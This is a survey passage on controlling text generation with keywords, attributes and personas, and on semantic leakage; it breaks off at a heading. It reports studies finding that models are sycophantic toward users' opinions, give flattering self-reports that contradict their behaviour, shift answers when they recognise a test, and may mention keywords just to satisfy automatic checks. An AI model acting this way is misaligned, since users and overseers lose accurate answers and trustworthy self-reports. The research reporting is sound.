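Readers can fairly reliably recognise a text that focuses on a topic if they know what the topic is. Bahrainian, Feucht and Eickhoff (2022), in *NEWTS*, paid people to write two summaries of each of 3,000 news articles, on two different topics. For 100 of the articles, three judges saw a topic, the summary written for it and an ordinary summary of the same article. They identified the topical summary 93% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so if the judges guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised about 86% of the topical summaries. Being shown the topic made this task easier than naming the topic themselves.

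A written summary shows what a reader took from a text without any prompting. *GUMsley* (Lin and Zeldes, 2024) therefore counts an entity as salient, or central to a document, if a human-written summary of the document mentions it. The collection covers 213 English documents in 12 genres and includes both named and unnamed entities. Only about 7% of its 29,899 entities were salient, with the lowest share in academic papers (3%) and the highest in video blogs (11%). Writers mention many things that hardly matter to the text as a whole, so a mention alone is weak evidence that something is central to it.

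A word can still be salient in this sense without the text centring on it. In one conversation from the collection, Miles talks with friends about going to a dance class at a place called Bahia and describes a woman he saw dancing there. The summary mentions Bahia, so it counts as salient, but it is only the setting. The test would be stricter if the reader had to summarise the text in one short phrase.

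The rule is easy to apply. Annotators only had to match things in the document with things in the summary, and they agreed on 98% of entities. Maddela and colleagues instead asked people to rate importance on a four-point scale, and the first two annotators gave the same rating only 63% of the time. Some of that gap comes from having four options rather than two.

### Counting related material

Another approach is to look for words that are related to the keyword but were not in the request. *FUDGE* used this approach to score topic control. Its system received each topic, such as space or politics, as a list of words. A model could score well on those words by repeating the list, so *FUDGE* used a second, held-out list for scoring. For each given word, it added the nearest word in meaning according to GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers. It skipped any candidate that contained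 a given word or was part of one, which ruled out most plurals.

The score is the average number of different held-out words in a text of 80 tokens. The researchers also asked people which texts were on topic:

| Method | Held-out words per text | Texts that raters marked as on topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 0.22 | 16% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on single keywords | 0.28 | 24% |
| Raising the probability of every given word | 0.14 | 49% |
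| Plug and Play Language Models | 0.48 | 45% |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 74–78% |

The third method often just repeated the given words. Raters marked about half of its texts as on topic, but it used fewer held-out words than GPT-2 did with no control. A few repeated keywords are apparently enough to make a text look on topic to a hurried rater, although the raters gave these texts only 2.5 out of 5 for fluency.

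The score is of little use for judging a single text. FUDGE's texts averaged 0.59, so at least 41% of them must have contained no held-out word, yet raters marked about three-quarters of all FUDGE's texts as on topic. The score works for comparing methods over hundreds of texts, as the researchers did with 420 per method.

There is also no natural threshold for how much related material is enough. In EntSUM, the people and organisations that annotators rated most important had an average of 8.56 relevant sentences each, about a quarter of an average article. A rule that half the sentences must concern the keyword would reject most of these entities.

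The position of a keyword might indicate whether a text is about it, since news writers usually put the subject first. Sasazawa and colleagues trained models to control this position, using special input tokens that gave the length of the text and the tenth of it in which each keyword should appear. In news summaries, this raised the share with the keyword in the right tenth from 19% to 49%, and the share that included the keyword at all from 71% to 86%. Control was best in the first tenth, where the model put the keyword in the right place 84% of the time and left it out 5% of the time. For the last tenth, the figures were 48% and 32%. The researchers suggest that a late keyword is harder to fit in because it has to agree with everything before it.

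A keyword's position is weak evidence of whether a text centres on it. The summaries of the rescued dog are about the same dog whether "true miracle dog" comes first, in the middle or last. The office story could open with the postcard and never mention it again.

### Swapping the keyword

If a text is about its keyword, a different keyword should produce a different text throughout. In *MEGATRON-CNTRL*, Xu, Patwary and colleagues (2020) tried changing the keywords in a system that writes five-sentence stories one sentence at a time. A language model predicts keywords for the next sentence, and a program looks up related statements in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. A second model ranks the statements by relevance, and a third writes the sentence from the top-ranked ones. A person can replace the predicted keywords at any step.

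The researchers replaced keywords with their opposites, which they expected to change the story most:

1. The smallest version of the system, with 124 million parameters, writes a story and its keywords.
2. A program finds the first keyword that has an antonym in WordNet, a dictionary database.
3. The system receives the story up to that point, the earlier keywords and the antonym, and writes the rest.
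4. Five people see both versions with their keywords and decide whether the story has changed to fit the antonym. The majority verdict counts.

Across 200 stories, the smallest system passed 77.5% of the time, a version with 355 million parameters passed 84.5%, and one with 8.3 billion passed 91.5%.

These are good results for control, but in some of the published stories the keyword changes the text without becoming its subject. One story begins with a man who has hiked up a hill. With the keyword "top", he enjoys the view. With "bottom", he sees a huge boulder at the bottom and then has to climb to the top, so the new keyword accounts for little more than one sentence. In another story, with the keyword "go", some bored friends go to a video game shop. With "come", a television show "begins to come on" and they watch that instead, which changes nearly the whole story without making it about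 coming.

The test also lacks a baseline. The system samples its words, so two stories written from the same keyword would differ as well. A fairer measure subtracts that ordinary variation. Let $y_k$ and $y'_k$ be two texts from the same keyword, $y_j$ a text from a different one, and $d$ any measure of how much two texts differ:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[d(y_k, y_j)] - \mathbb{E}[d(y_k, y'_k)]$$

A value near zero means the keyword made hardly any difference. The value also depends on the choice of $d$. Moving the brothers to a windmill counts as a large change if $d$ compares wording, but as a small one if it compares plots. The small value is the right one here because the windmill is only a setting.

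### Summaries focused on one person or topic

Summaries are a convenient place to study centring, because an article usually has several possible subjects and people can write a model answer for each. EntSUM contains 2,788 such answers for 645 *New York Times* articles, each about one person or organisation. Maddela and colleagues compared several systems' summaries with them using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts have in common on a scale from 0 to 100:

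| How the summary was made | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| CTRLsum, given the entity's name | 32.5 |
| The article's first three sentences | 34.4 |
| GSum, with no information about the entity | 40.3 |
| GSum, adapted and given the name | 51.7 |
| GSum, adapted and given the sentences that mention the entity | 61.5 |
| The first three sentences that mention the entity | 68.4 |
| The first three sentences that annotators marked as relevant | 75.7 |

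CTRLsum, which takes keywords in front of the article, did worse than a summariser that ignored the entity. Copying three sentences that contained the entity's name beat every neural system. The reference summaries inflate the scores for copying, because people wrote them by joining sentences from the article and fewer than 1% of the words are new. But that bias can't easily explain why the adapted GSum scored almost ten points higher when it received the relevant sentences instead of the name. The name identified the subject of the summary, but the system still had to find the relevant material.

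Xiao, Miculicich and colleagues (2022), in *Attend to the Right Context*, tested this distinction directly. They gave the same summarisers an entity in two ways. One was to put the name in front of the article. The other was to change the model's attention, the calculation that decides how much each part of the article influences the next word:

$$A' = w\,R + (1 - w)\,A$$

Here $A$ is the model's usual attention, $R$ gives more weight to the parts of the article most similar to the keyword, and $w$ sets the strength of control. The researchers also spread $R$ over neighbouring words. Otherwise, most of the extra attention might have gone to the name itself rather than to what the article reports about the person.

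On EntSUM, putting the entity's name in front of the input made almost no difference to the scores of the summarisers BART and PEGASUS, while changing their attention to direct them to the surrounding material helped somewhat. BART scored 30.5 without the entity, 30.7 with the name in front and 34.4 with the change in attention. PEGASUS scored 36.4, 37.0 and 39.0. On NEWTS, where the keywords are general topic words that may not occur in the article, each model's three versions scored within a point of each other.

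One article in the test was about a police operation in internet chat rooms, and the requested entity was a radio reporter charged in a separate case. CTRLsum wrote one sentence about him and then returned to the operation. With $w$ at 0.12, BART wrote five sentences, all about the reporter or his lawyers. With $w$ at 0.30, it only repeated his surname (the fourth text in the table of awkward cases).

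Putting a name in front can work much better once a model has learned what the name is for. After training on ten examples, BART's score with the name in front rose from 30.7 to 39.5, and CTRLsum's rose from 36.0 to 51.6. Some of this gain may come from learning to copy sentences, which scores well against the reference summaries. Still, the gain suggests that the models had lacked a clear signal that the name was meant as the subject.

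NEWTS offers some evidence about how to give that signal. Bahrainian and colleagues trained summarisers with different descriptions of the same topic, among them ten bare words ("court, judge, case, appeal" and so on) and a full sentence beginning "This topic is about". They scored the summaries with a topic model, a statistical model that estimates how much of a text belongs to a topic from the words in it:

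| Model | No topic given | Ten bare words | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.153 |
| ProphetNet | 0.132 | 0.136 | 0.163 |
| T5-large | 0.137 | 0.160 | 0.146 |

A topic sentence clearly improved the focus of T5-base and ProphetNet, while the ten topic words alone barely did, even though they were the topic model's most probable words and repeating them should have raised the score. T5-large is an exception to the paper's conclusion that topic sentences work best.

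An example from the same paper shows how a summary can mention its topic repeatedly without being about it. The article describes a band that wrote a sarcastic song about the airline Ryanair. Given topic words about airlines, BART summarized how the band came to write the song and added at the end that other passengers had complained too. The human summary for that topic is about Ryanair's rude staff, its surcharges and its campaign to improve its image. Bahrainian and colleagues present BART's summary as a good result, but a reader would probably say it is about the band.

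These summarisers are old, and newer work such as *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization* (2025) uses NEWTS with Gemma and Llama 3 instead. Lin and Zeldes tested GPT-4, which is also dated, on 24 documents. They scored the entities in its summaries by F1, which is high only if a summary mentions most of the salient entities and few others. GPT-4 scored 0.50 unaided and 0.59 when the prompt listed three salient entities with the instruction "make sure to include the following words". It scored 0.49 when the prompt listed its own guesses at the three most salient entities, so the instruction helped only when someone had already identified the salient entities.

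### Why a model may mention without centring

One explanation for passing mentions is that a mention satisfies the literal request and automatic checks reward the word's presence. The rest of the prompt may set a different subject, so a model can write about that subject, fit the keyword in somewhere and appear to have succeeded.

If the prompt says "include this word", a mention satisfies the request by definition. Among the texts that contain the word, the model then favors those it was already more likely to write. Suppose that, out of every thousand stories a model would write, one is about a lighthouse and five others mention one in passing. If the request is only for the word, one in six acceptable stories is about a lighthouse. Given a bare keyword, a current chatbot may well write about the subject more often than this, because instruction tuning trains it to treat a short prompt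 as a request about that thing. The premise that a mention is enough is weakest in that case and strongest when the prompt gives a long list of keywords with an explicit instruction to include them.

There is good evidence that evaluation checks reward the mere presence of a keyword. Coverage and instance success do this by design because they rely on word searches, and measures of meaning can do it by accident. Xiao and colleagues measured how similar in meaning NEWTS summaries were to their topic words. PEGASUS scored 26.9 without the topic words, 28.8 with the change in attention and 32.2 with the words placed before the article. The researchers think the last score was high because PEGASUS tends to copy the start of its input, so the topic words ended up in the summary.

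None of this shows that rewards during training taught models to mention keywords in passing. Researchers could test that by training two copies of a model, rewarding one when the keyword appears and the other when a reader can work out the keyword from the text, and then comparing how they handle bare keywords.

The rest of the prompt can give a story a different subject from the keyword. Xu and colleagues noticed that their system sometimes mentioned a keyword without centring the story on it. In their example, three sentences describe a man who makes money by trading commodities, and the next keyword is "realize". The system wrote that he realized the new trades were his best idea and left his job. The researchers attribute this to RAKE, the program that extracted keywords for training, because it sometimes chose words that represented a sentence poorly, but they did not test this. The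 three sentences about trading are a simpler explanation. When "keep" replaced "realize", the system wrote that he decided to keep trading, so the story was still about trading. It is also hard to imagine a story centred on "realize".

Xiao and colleagues similarly found, across many articles, that their change to the model's attention tended to help most when the requested summary differed most from a general summary of the article. In those cases, the model is most likely to write about the article's main subject instead of the keyword, and putting a name in front of the text does little to change that.

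### Interests in personalised exercises

Recent work in education also looks at shallow keyword use. A program that writes exercises around a student's hobby can include the hobby without making the exercise about it. Some exercises still depend on the hobby more than others. "Maya has 12 basketballs and gives away 5" would be the same problem with melons, but a problem about how many free throws a player must make to raise her average to 80% depends on how basketball works. Swapping the keyword quickly shows which kind of problem it is.

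*Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) describes this difference as depth, meaning how well a task matches what the student really does when pursuing the interest. It cites earlier research that treats depth as a key factor in making personalised tasks effective. It notes that school story problems often describe events that would never happen, to make the mathematics work.

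Students notice some of these failures. In *Flawed but Memorable* (2026), computing students judged analogies that an AI had written around their interests. Some called the personalisation artificial when an analogy fitted badly, and matching an interest was not enough if it made the explanation less complete. One student who knew both the manga series *One Piece* and linked lists, a way of storing data, could see that an analogy between them was well made, but someone who knew only one would have had less to judge it by.

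A reader test can miss shallow use of a keyword. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) collected feedback from middle-school students on AI-personalised mathematics problems, with about 450 responses to each of three open questions. The students mostly commented on surface features, such as references to popular culture, and paid less attention to depth. Students objected in only 13 cases that some part of the context was inaccurate or not something they would do. One wrote, "I wouldn't buy earbuds, but TikTok shop is really cool."

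## How strongly an attribute word changes tone, style and character

The prompt "short story, lighthouse, melancholy" asks for both a thing and an attribute. A program can at least check for the lighthouse by searching the story for the word. Searching for "melancholy" is useless, because a story can be melancholy throughout without containing the word, and a cheerful story can mention somebody's melancholy in passing. Checking whether melancholy is the main subject doesn't work either, since an essay about melancholy can be brisk and funny.

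An attribute also varies in degree. A story can be slightly or extremely melancholy, so any measure of melancholy needs a scale, whereas a keyword is simply included or not. The attribute is also a property of the whole text, because a melancholy story can turn comic in any later paragraph, while a single mention of a lighthouse is enough to count that word as included.

Attribute words can fail in two ways that a required word cannot. They may change the requested attribute too little or too much (miscalibration), or they may change a property the user didn't ask to change (a side effect). For example, asking for a melancholy story may also make it twice as long.

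### Texts as points in a space

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured both errors in a rewriting task. They used fixed rules to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. For instance, the reading difficulty score depends on sentence length and syllables per word, and the formality score depends on the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The four scores make each text a point in a four-dimensional space.

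Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the text the user wants and $\hat z$ the text the model returns. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

To split this error in two, write $e = z^* - \hat z$ for the gap that remains and $u$ for the direction of the request, an arrow of length one that points from $z_0$ to $z^*$. Then:

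$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert e - (e \cdot u)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is the part of the gap along the requested direction, divided by the size of the change the user asked for. The side-effect score, which the paper calls orthogonality, is the part at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the change the model made.

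Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for length. The user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without making the text longer. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for length.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2}$ | 0.32 |
| Miscalibration | $0.1 / 0.4$ | 0.25 |
| Side effects | $0.3 / \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}$ | 0.71 |

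The model made three-quarters of the requested change in difficulty, but it changed the length by the same amount. A side-effect score of 0.71 always means that the model changed other attributes as much as it changed the requested one.

When a request names several attributes, the side-effect score also counts uneven fulfilment as a side effect. Suppose the user had asked for a text that was harder and longer, by 0.3 each, and the model made it harder by 0.3 but left the length alone. The score is again 0.71, although the model changed nothing that the user wanted left alone. This affects the main results, because each request in the main test named three of the four attributes.

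### What happened when models rewrote texts

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from a pool of news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses, and set 32 goals for each, for a total of 2,048 requests. A typical prompt asked for a text to be "slightly more formal" or "much" harder to read. "Slightly" meant a change below 0.2, and "much" meant one above 0.5. Because these words are imprecise, the researchers scored the outputs in the same broad bands.

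The models included several GPT versions up to GPT-4.1, Llama 3, Qwen3 and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. All of them are now old, so newer models may well do better. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking attribute levels at random, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved with size, and the best median on a single attempt was 0.718, about the same as in the worked example.

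Some of that 0.718 must come from uneven fulfilment, but real side effects also occurred. When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal as it made it harder to read. The two scores don't have to rise together, because a long sentence full of long words can still be chatty. The model's median steering error was also higher when it had to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions (0.535) than when both moved the same way (0.404).

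Rewording the prompt improved only calibration. The researchers tried adding specific instructions on how to change an attribute, asking the model to explain its edits, and warning it not to change anything else. On the small Llama model, specific instructions without the warning lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects stayed high under every prompt, though the warning reduced them somewhat in some versions. Perhaps the warning makes a model limit all changes, including the ones the user wants.

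Best-of-N sampling worked better. The model writes $N$ rewrites, a program scores each one, and the user gets the one with the lowest steering error. With only four attempts, the small Llama model reached a median error of 0.404 and beat every model's single attempts, including GPT-4.1's. It could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Beyond four attempts, each doubling of $N$ lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a program that can score the attribute, which is easy to write for length but much harder for melancholy.

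Finally, Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the small model to produce low steering errors. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, with a request to change only one of them. That removes the problem of uneven fulfilment, so here the side-effect score means what its name suggests. These are averages over 1,024 requests:

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
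|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model had a low side-effect score partly because it returned the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. Its miscalibration was 0.986, so on average it missed by almost the full size of the requested change. Training on the full steering error stopped the copying and reduced miscalibration by more than two-thirds, but slightly increased side effects. Training on miscalibration or side effects alone made the other worse.

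The paper also reports that training disentangled difficulty and formality. For requests that moved the two attributes in the same direction, the average side-effect score rose from 0.216 before training to 0.322 after. For requests that moved them in opposite directions, it fell from 0.330 to 0.317. The gap closed almost entirely because side effects got worse for the same-direction requests, which had been the easier ones.

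### What people expect of an emotion word

Counting syllables can't show whether a sentence sounds ashamed, so Choudhury and colleagues asked people to judge sentences that models had written from three keywords and an emotion. But the judges were native English speakers recruited online, not users of the assistive devices the researchers had in mind. Someone who depends on such a device to speak may be much less forgiving of a sentence in the wrong tone.

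GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 received each of 18 emotions in four forms:

- as a word, such as "anxious"
- as an emoji
- as three numbers from −5 to +5, for how pleasant the feeling is (valence), how much energy it has (arousal) and how much control the person has over it (dominance)
- as the same three ratings in words, such as "very high"

Each participant saw an emotion expressed as a word, an emoji, a rating in words or a number, and chose the best-fitting of four sentences, one generated from each form. If the form made no difference, 25% of choices would be the sentence generated from the form shown. Participants who saw a word picked the sentence generated from that word 62% of the time with GPT-4 and 58% with LLaMA-3. For emojis, the figure was only 30% with GPT-4. Ratings in words reached 52% with GPT-4 and 31% with LLaMA-3, while numbers did very poorly. "Very high" therefore seems to be a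 better instruction than "+4.0" for setting the strength of an emotion.

Agreement depended on the emotion. When GPT-4 received emotion words, participants agreed perfectly about "grateful", "anxious", "embarrassed" and "guilty". Of these four, only "guilty" also had perfect agreement with LLaMA-3. Participants also rated on a five-point scale how well a sentence conveyed its emotion, and most ratings were fairly high. LLaMA-3 had trouble with "surprised" and "excited" when it received the words, but managed both when it received ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. The researchers couldn't explain these differences.

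Emotion words also differ in intensity. In the study's ratings, "annoyed", "angry" and "furious" have arousal levels of 0, 2.5 and 4. In principle, a user can make a complaint stronger by choosing a more intense word. But participants judged each sentence against its own emotion, so the study doesn't show whether readers would find a "furious" sentence stronger than an "angry" one.

GPT-4 wrote "I feel so nervous about my math finals this semester" for the word "anxious." The sentence conveys the emotion by naming it with a synonym. Ten words leave little room for anything else, but a whole story that repeatedly described its characters as nervous would be badly written.

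### Nine levels of a character trait

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari et al., 2023) is the most thorough attempt to set the strength of a trait with words. The study used the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. It described these traits with 104 adjectives in pairs of opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative". Adding "a bit", "very" or "extremely" gave nine levels, from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative".

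A prompt told the model to answer as a person with a short biography and a full set of adjectives for one trait, all at the same level. The model then rated 300 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, each in a separate prompt, and received a score from 1 to 5 for every trait. The largest possible range is therefore 4. The table gives median scores for extraversion at the lowest and highest levels, then the average range across all five traits:

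| Model | Extraversion, lowest and highest level | Average range, one trait set at a time | Average range, all five set at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 1.07 and 4.98 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 and 4.90 | 3.54 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1.07 and 4.72 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 1.67 and 4.12 | 2.01 | 0.62 |

In the two strongest models, the adjectives moved a trait's score across nearly the whole scale. The adjectives had less control over the scores in every model when the prompt set all five traits at once, and the smallest model in the table lost most of its score range. When the prompt set a single trait, scores for the other traits mostly stayed the same, with conscientiousness and neuroticism changing the most.

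The paper's main measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if every step up in the prompt brings a higher score. It averaged at least 0.80 in 11 of the 12 models tested, but it doesn't measure how large the steps are. Mistral 7B Instruct also reached 0.80 for extraversion, so its scores were in roughly the right order, but they were badly miscalibrated. Its median score rose only from 2.32 to 3.10 between "extremely" introverted and "extremely" extraverted.

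### The adjective or the trait

One possible objection is that a model could produce these results without having the trait. If a prompt describes somebody as extremely talkative, the model can agree that this person is the life of the party from the meaning of the words alone. The questionnaire would then measure how well the model recognises paraphrases of its own prompt.

Serapio-García and colleagues expected a model to reuse the adjectives less in social media posts about work, family and television than in other kinds of writing, so they had the four largest models in their families write such posts from the same descriptions. A separate program, built to estimate personality from real people's posts, scored the posts. The correlation between the prompted level and this score averaged 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. The weakest single result was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM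 540B.

The posts are only a partial answer to the objection. One introverted character has baked a cake for a friend's birthday and hopes to get out of going to the party, which shows the trait without naming it. But the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's highly neurotic posts include "depressed" and "nervous", which were both in the prompt. One sample of low agreeableness repeats "I hate people" again and again. Rescoring the posts without the prompt's adjectives would show how much of the correlation depends on those words. The 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, makes the modest claim that a model's style "can mimic" human traits.

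A harder test is whether the adjective affects the choices a model makes. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models personas built from trait keywords. They tested an agreeable persona for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to other people's opinions. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. They also had a persona with strong self-regulation play a card game that measures risk-taking.

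The researchers then tested how well each score predicted which prompt a model had received. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 37 to 81, depending on how the persona was phrased. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. Risk-taking predicted the self-regulation persona no better. On the questionnaire, the self-regulation persona also lowered agreeableness and openness, and it raised conscientiousness even more than it raised self-regulation.

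*Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which personas explained much of the variation in models' survey answers but had little effect on how models labelled texts.

One defence is that the Big Five are too broad for this test. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in people, such traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20. They therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour they were about to test, for instance whether the models intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. Big Five scores did not predict the models' behaviour. Answers to the specific questions did correlate with it when the question and the task were in the same conversation, at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is about the human level.

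When self-report and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, their correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty but vanished for sycophancy (from 0.47 to −0.07). So for sycophancy, the model's stated intention predicted its behaviour only while the statement was still in its context. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 character descriptions. These usually made a model's self-reports more consistent across conversations, but didn't create a link between self-report and behaviour in any model that lacked one.

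Models' accounts of themselves are unreliable even without a persona. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas and asked 25 models for advice. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. Yet on dilemmas that divided human judges, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. In another dilemma, a user had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human judges favored waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking it.

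The flattering self-ratings may be partly a reaction to being tested. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models give more socially desirable answers when the prompts make clear that they are taking a personality test. Advising someone else to be impulsive also differs somewhat from being impulsive, so some of the mismatch may come from comparing the two.

How much the objection matters depends on what the attribute word is for. A melancholy story only needs to read as melancholy. But a model prompted to be a "cautious" financial adviser has failed if it describes itself as cautious and then recommends the risky fund. For the adviser, naming the behaviour ("recommend waiting if the client hasn't checked their savings") would probably be safer than naming the trait, although none of these studies compared the two kinds of prompt.

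In some settings, trait adjectives can affect a model's choices even when there is no room to display the trait in prose. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) put the same kind of "extremely" descriptions in front of benchmark questions. Prompts for low conscientiousness, which used words such as "lazy", "negligent" and "careless", led to clearly worse results on tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. A user who wanted only a relaxed, untidy tone would also have got more wrong answers, which is a serious side effect even if the model was only imitating a careless person.

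## Words that influence text they were not meant to influence

An attribute word such as "careless" is supposed to change the output, even if it also changes things the user wanted to keep. But words included only as background, such as a name, a hobby or a favourite colour, can affect the output too. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, called this semantic leakage. In their tests, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

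### Leakage and sensible inference

Semantic leakage is the influence of a prompt word on parts of the output to which it has no logical bearing. Some background does have a bearing. If a man is vegetarian, a model should be less likely to name steak as his favourite food. One way to separate the two is to compare how much a word $w$ changes the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ in the model and in the real world:

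$$\text{leakage} = \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(a \mid q, w)}{p_{\text{model}}(a \mid q)} - \log \frac{p_{\text{world}}(a \mid q, w)}{p_{\text{world}}(a \mid q)}$$

For the vegetarian and steak, both terms are strongly negative and roughly cancel out. People who like koalas are no more likely than anyone else to eat eucalyptus leaves, so the second term is about zero and the whole change in the model's answer is leakage.

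In practice, nobody knows the real-world probabilities, and some cases are arguable. One Llama 2 model wrote that the father of John, who likes dolphins, is a marine biologist, and the children of marine biologists probably like dolphins more than most people. It is harder to defend the same model's output when John likes tigers, where it wrote that his father works "as a tiger in a zoo".

An answer about eucalyptus could be defended as a fair prediction of the text, even if it is a poor guess about the man. Writers rarely mention koalas for no reason, and in a riddle or a picture book the next sentence might well be about eucalyptus. Gonen and colleagues themselves compare leaked answers to children's stories. But this defence doesn't help a user who mentioned the koalas in passing and wanted a believable character.

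### The Leak-Rate

Gonen and colleagues measure leakage with pairs of prompts:

1. The model completes a control prompt, such as "His favorite food is".
2. It completes a test prompt that adds an unrelated concept: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is".
3. A program measures how similar in meaning each answer is to the concept.
4. The pair scores 1 if the test answer is closer to the concept, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 if they are equally close.
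5. The average score over all pairs, as a percentage, is the Leak-Rate.

Here is the calculation for four pairs, with invented answers and similarities:

| Concept | Control answer | Test answer | Similarity of control | Similarity of test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| koalas | pizza | eucalyptus leaves | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
| yellow | teacher | school bus driver | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 |
| mice | pasta | pasta | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
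| tigers | sushi | pizza | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 |

The Leak-Rate is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. A model that ignored the concept would score about 50%, because its test answer would be closer about half the time by chance. If a share $\lambda$ of pairs show leakage and the rest split evenly, the Leak-Rate is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/2$, so $\lambda$ is twice the Leak-Rate minus one. A rate of 62.5% therefore suggests leakage in about a quarter of the pairs. The Leak-Rate doesn't measure how strong the leakage was, since a tiny difference in similarity counts as much as a large one.

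Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts and ran them on 13 GPT and Llama models, collecting ten answers at each of four temperatures where possible. Every model scored well above 50% on all three of their similarity measures. GPT-4o scored from 70% to 85% depending on the measure, which by the formula above means leakage in 41% to 70% of pairs. The scores are useful for comparing models on one measure, but not for estimating how often leakage happens.

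Instruction-tuned Llama models showed more leakage than their base models (78% compared with 70% for Llama 3 8B). Ren and Wang found that repeating a word affects instruction-tuned models less, but they measured the probability of the same word, whereas the Leak-Rate measures related ideas. Leakage in the Llama models was also highest at temperature zero, so the leaked answer often came from the model's most probable words rather than from random sampling.

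Larger models may show more leakage because the prompt affects their output more. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Gonen and colleagues' prompts and 720 new ones about colours. On the colour prompts, the smallest model had the lowest Leak-Rate, 61% on both similarity measures. But it had the character see a tree in the yard whether the house was painted charcoal black, emerald green, chestnut brown or coral orange. The largest model produced a ghostly figure for the black house and a squirrel on the roof for the brown one. A model may therefore have a low Leak-Rate only because it ignores context. Smilga also points out that leakage sometimes makes the writing more varied.

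The model with 3 billion parameters had the highest leakage score in most of the tests, mainly because it kept repeating words from the prompt. For example, it described a cake with "tangerine orange" icing and "tangerine orange" candles. The measure also counts justified repetition as leakage, such as when a character sees the green house that the prompt described.

### A concept that belongs to somebody else

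One explanation for leakage is that the model infers a coherent picture of a person from very little information. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, October 2026) tested this by linking the concept to one person and asking about another, with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's liking for koalas should not affect the answer about Michael, but all nine models still had Leak-Rates well above 50%. Four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

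Chen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of a concept is enough to influence the answer. Their result counts against the idea that the model is profiling one person, but it doesn't rule out that models expect neighbouring sentences to be connected. All the prompts were short, and a two-sentence text about Henry's koalas and Michael's dinner would be odd if the two had nothing in common. Placing the koalas somewhere in a page of other facts would test the conclusion better.

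The same study found that stereotypes can leak in this way. The models read a sentence such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" or "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and then gave the person's likely gender. Shopping there is some evidence that a person is a woman and walking past is hardly any, although the researchers count any preference for one gender as bias. When a concept with female associations was merely part of the scene, the share of "female" answers rose from 14% to 35%. Across all 124 gendered concepts, mere presence had 73% of the effect of direct involvement. In four base models, where the researchers could compare the probabilities of "she" and "he", the figure was 81%.

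### Forbidden words

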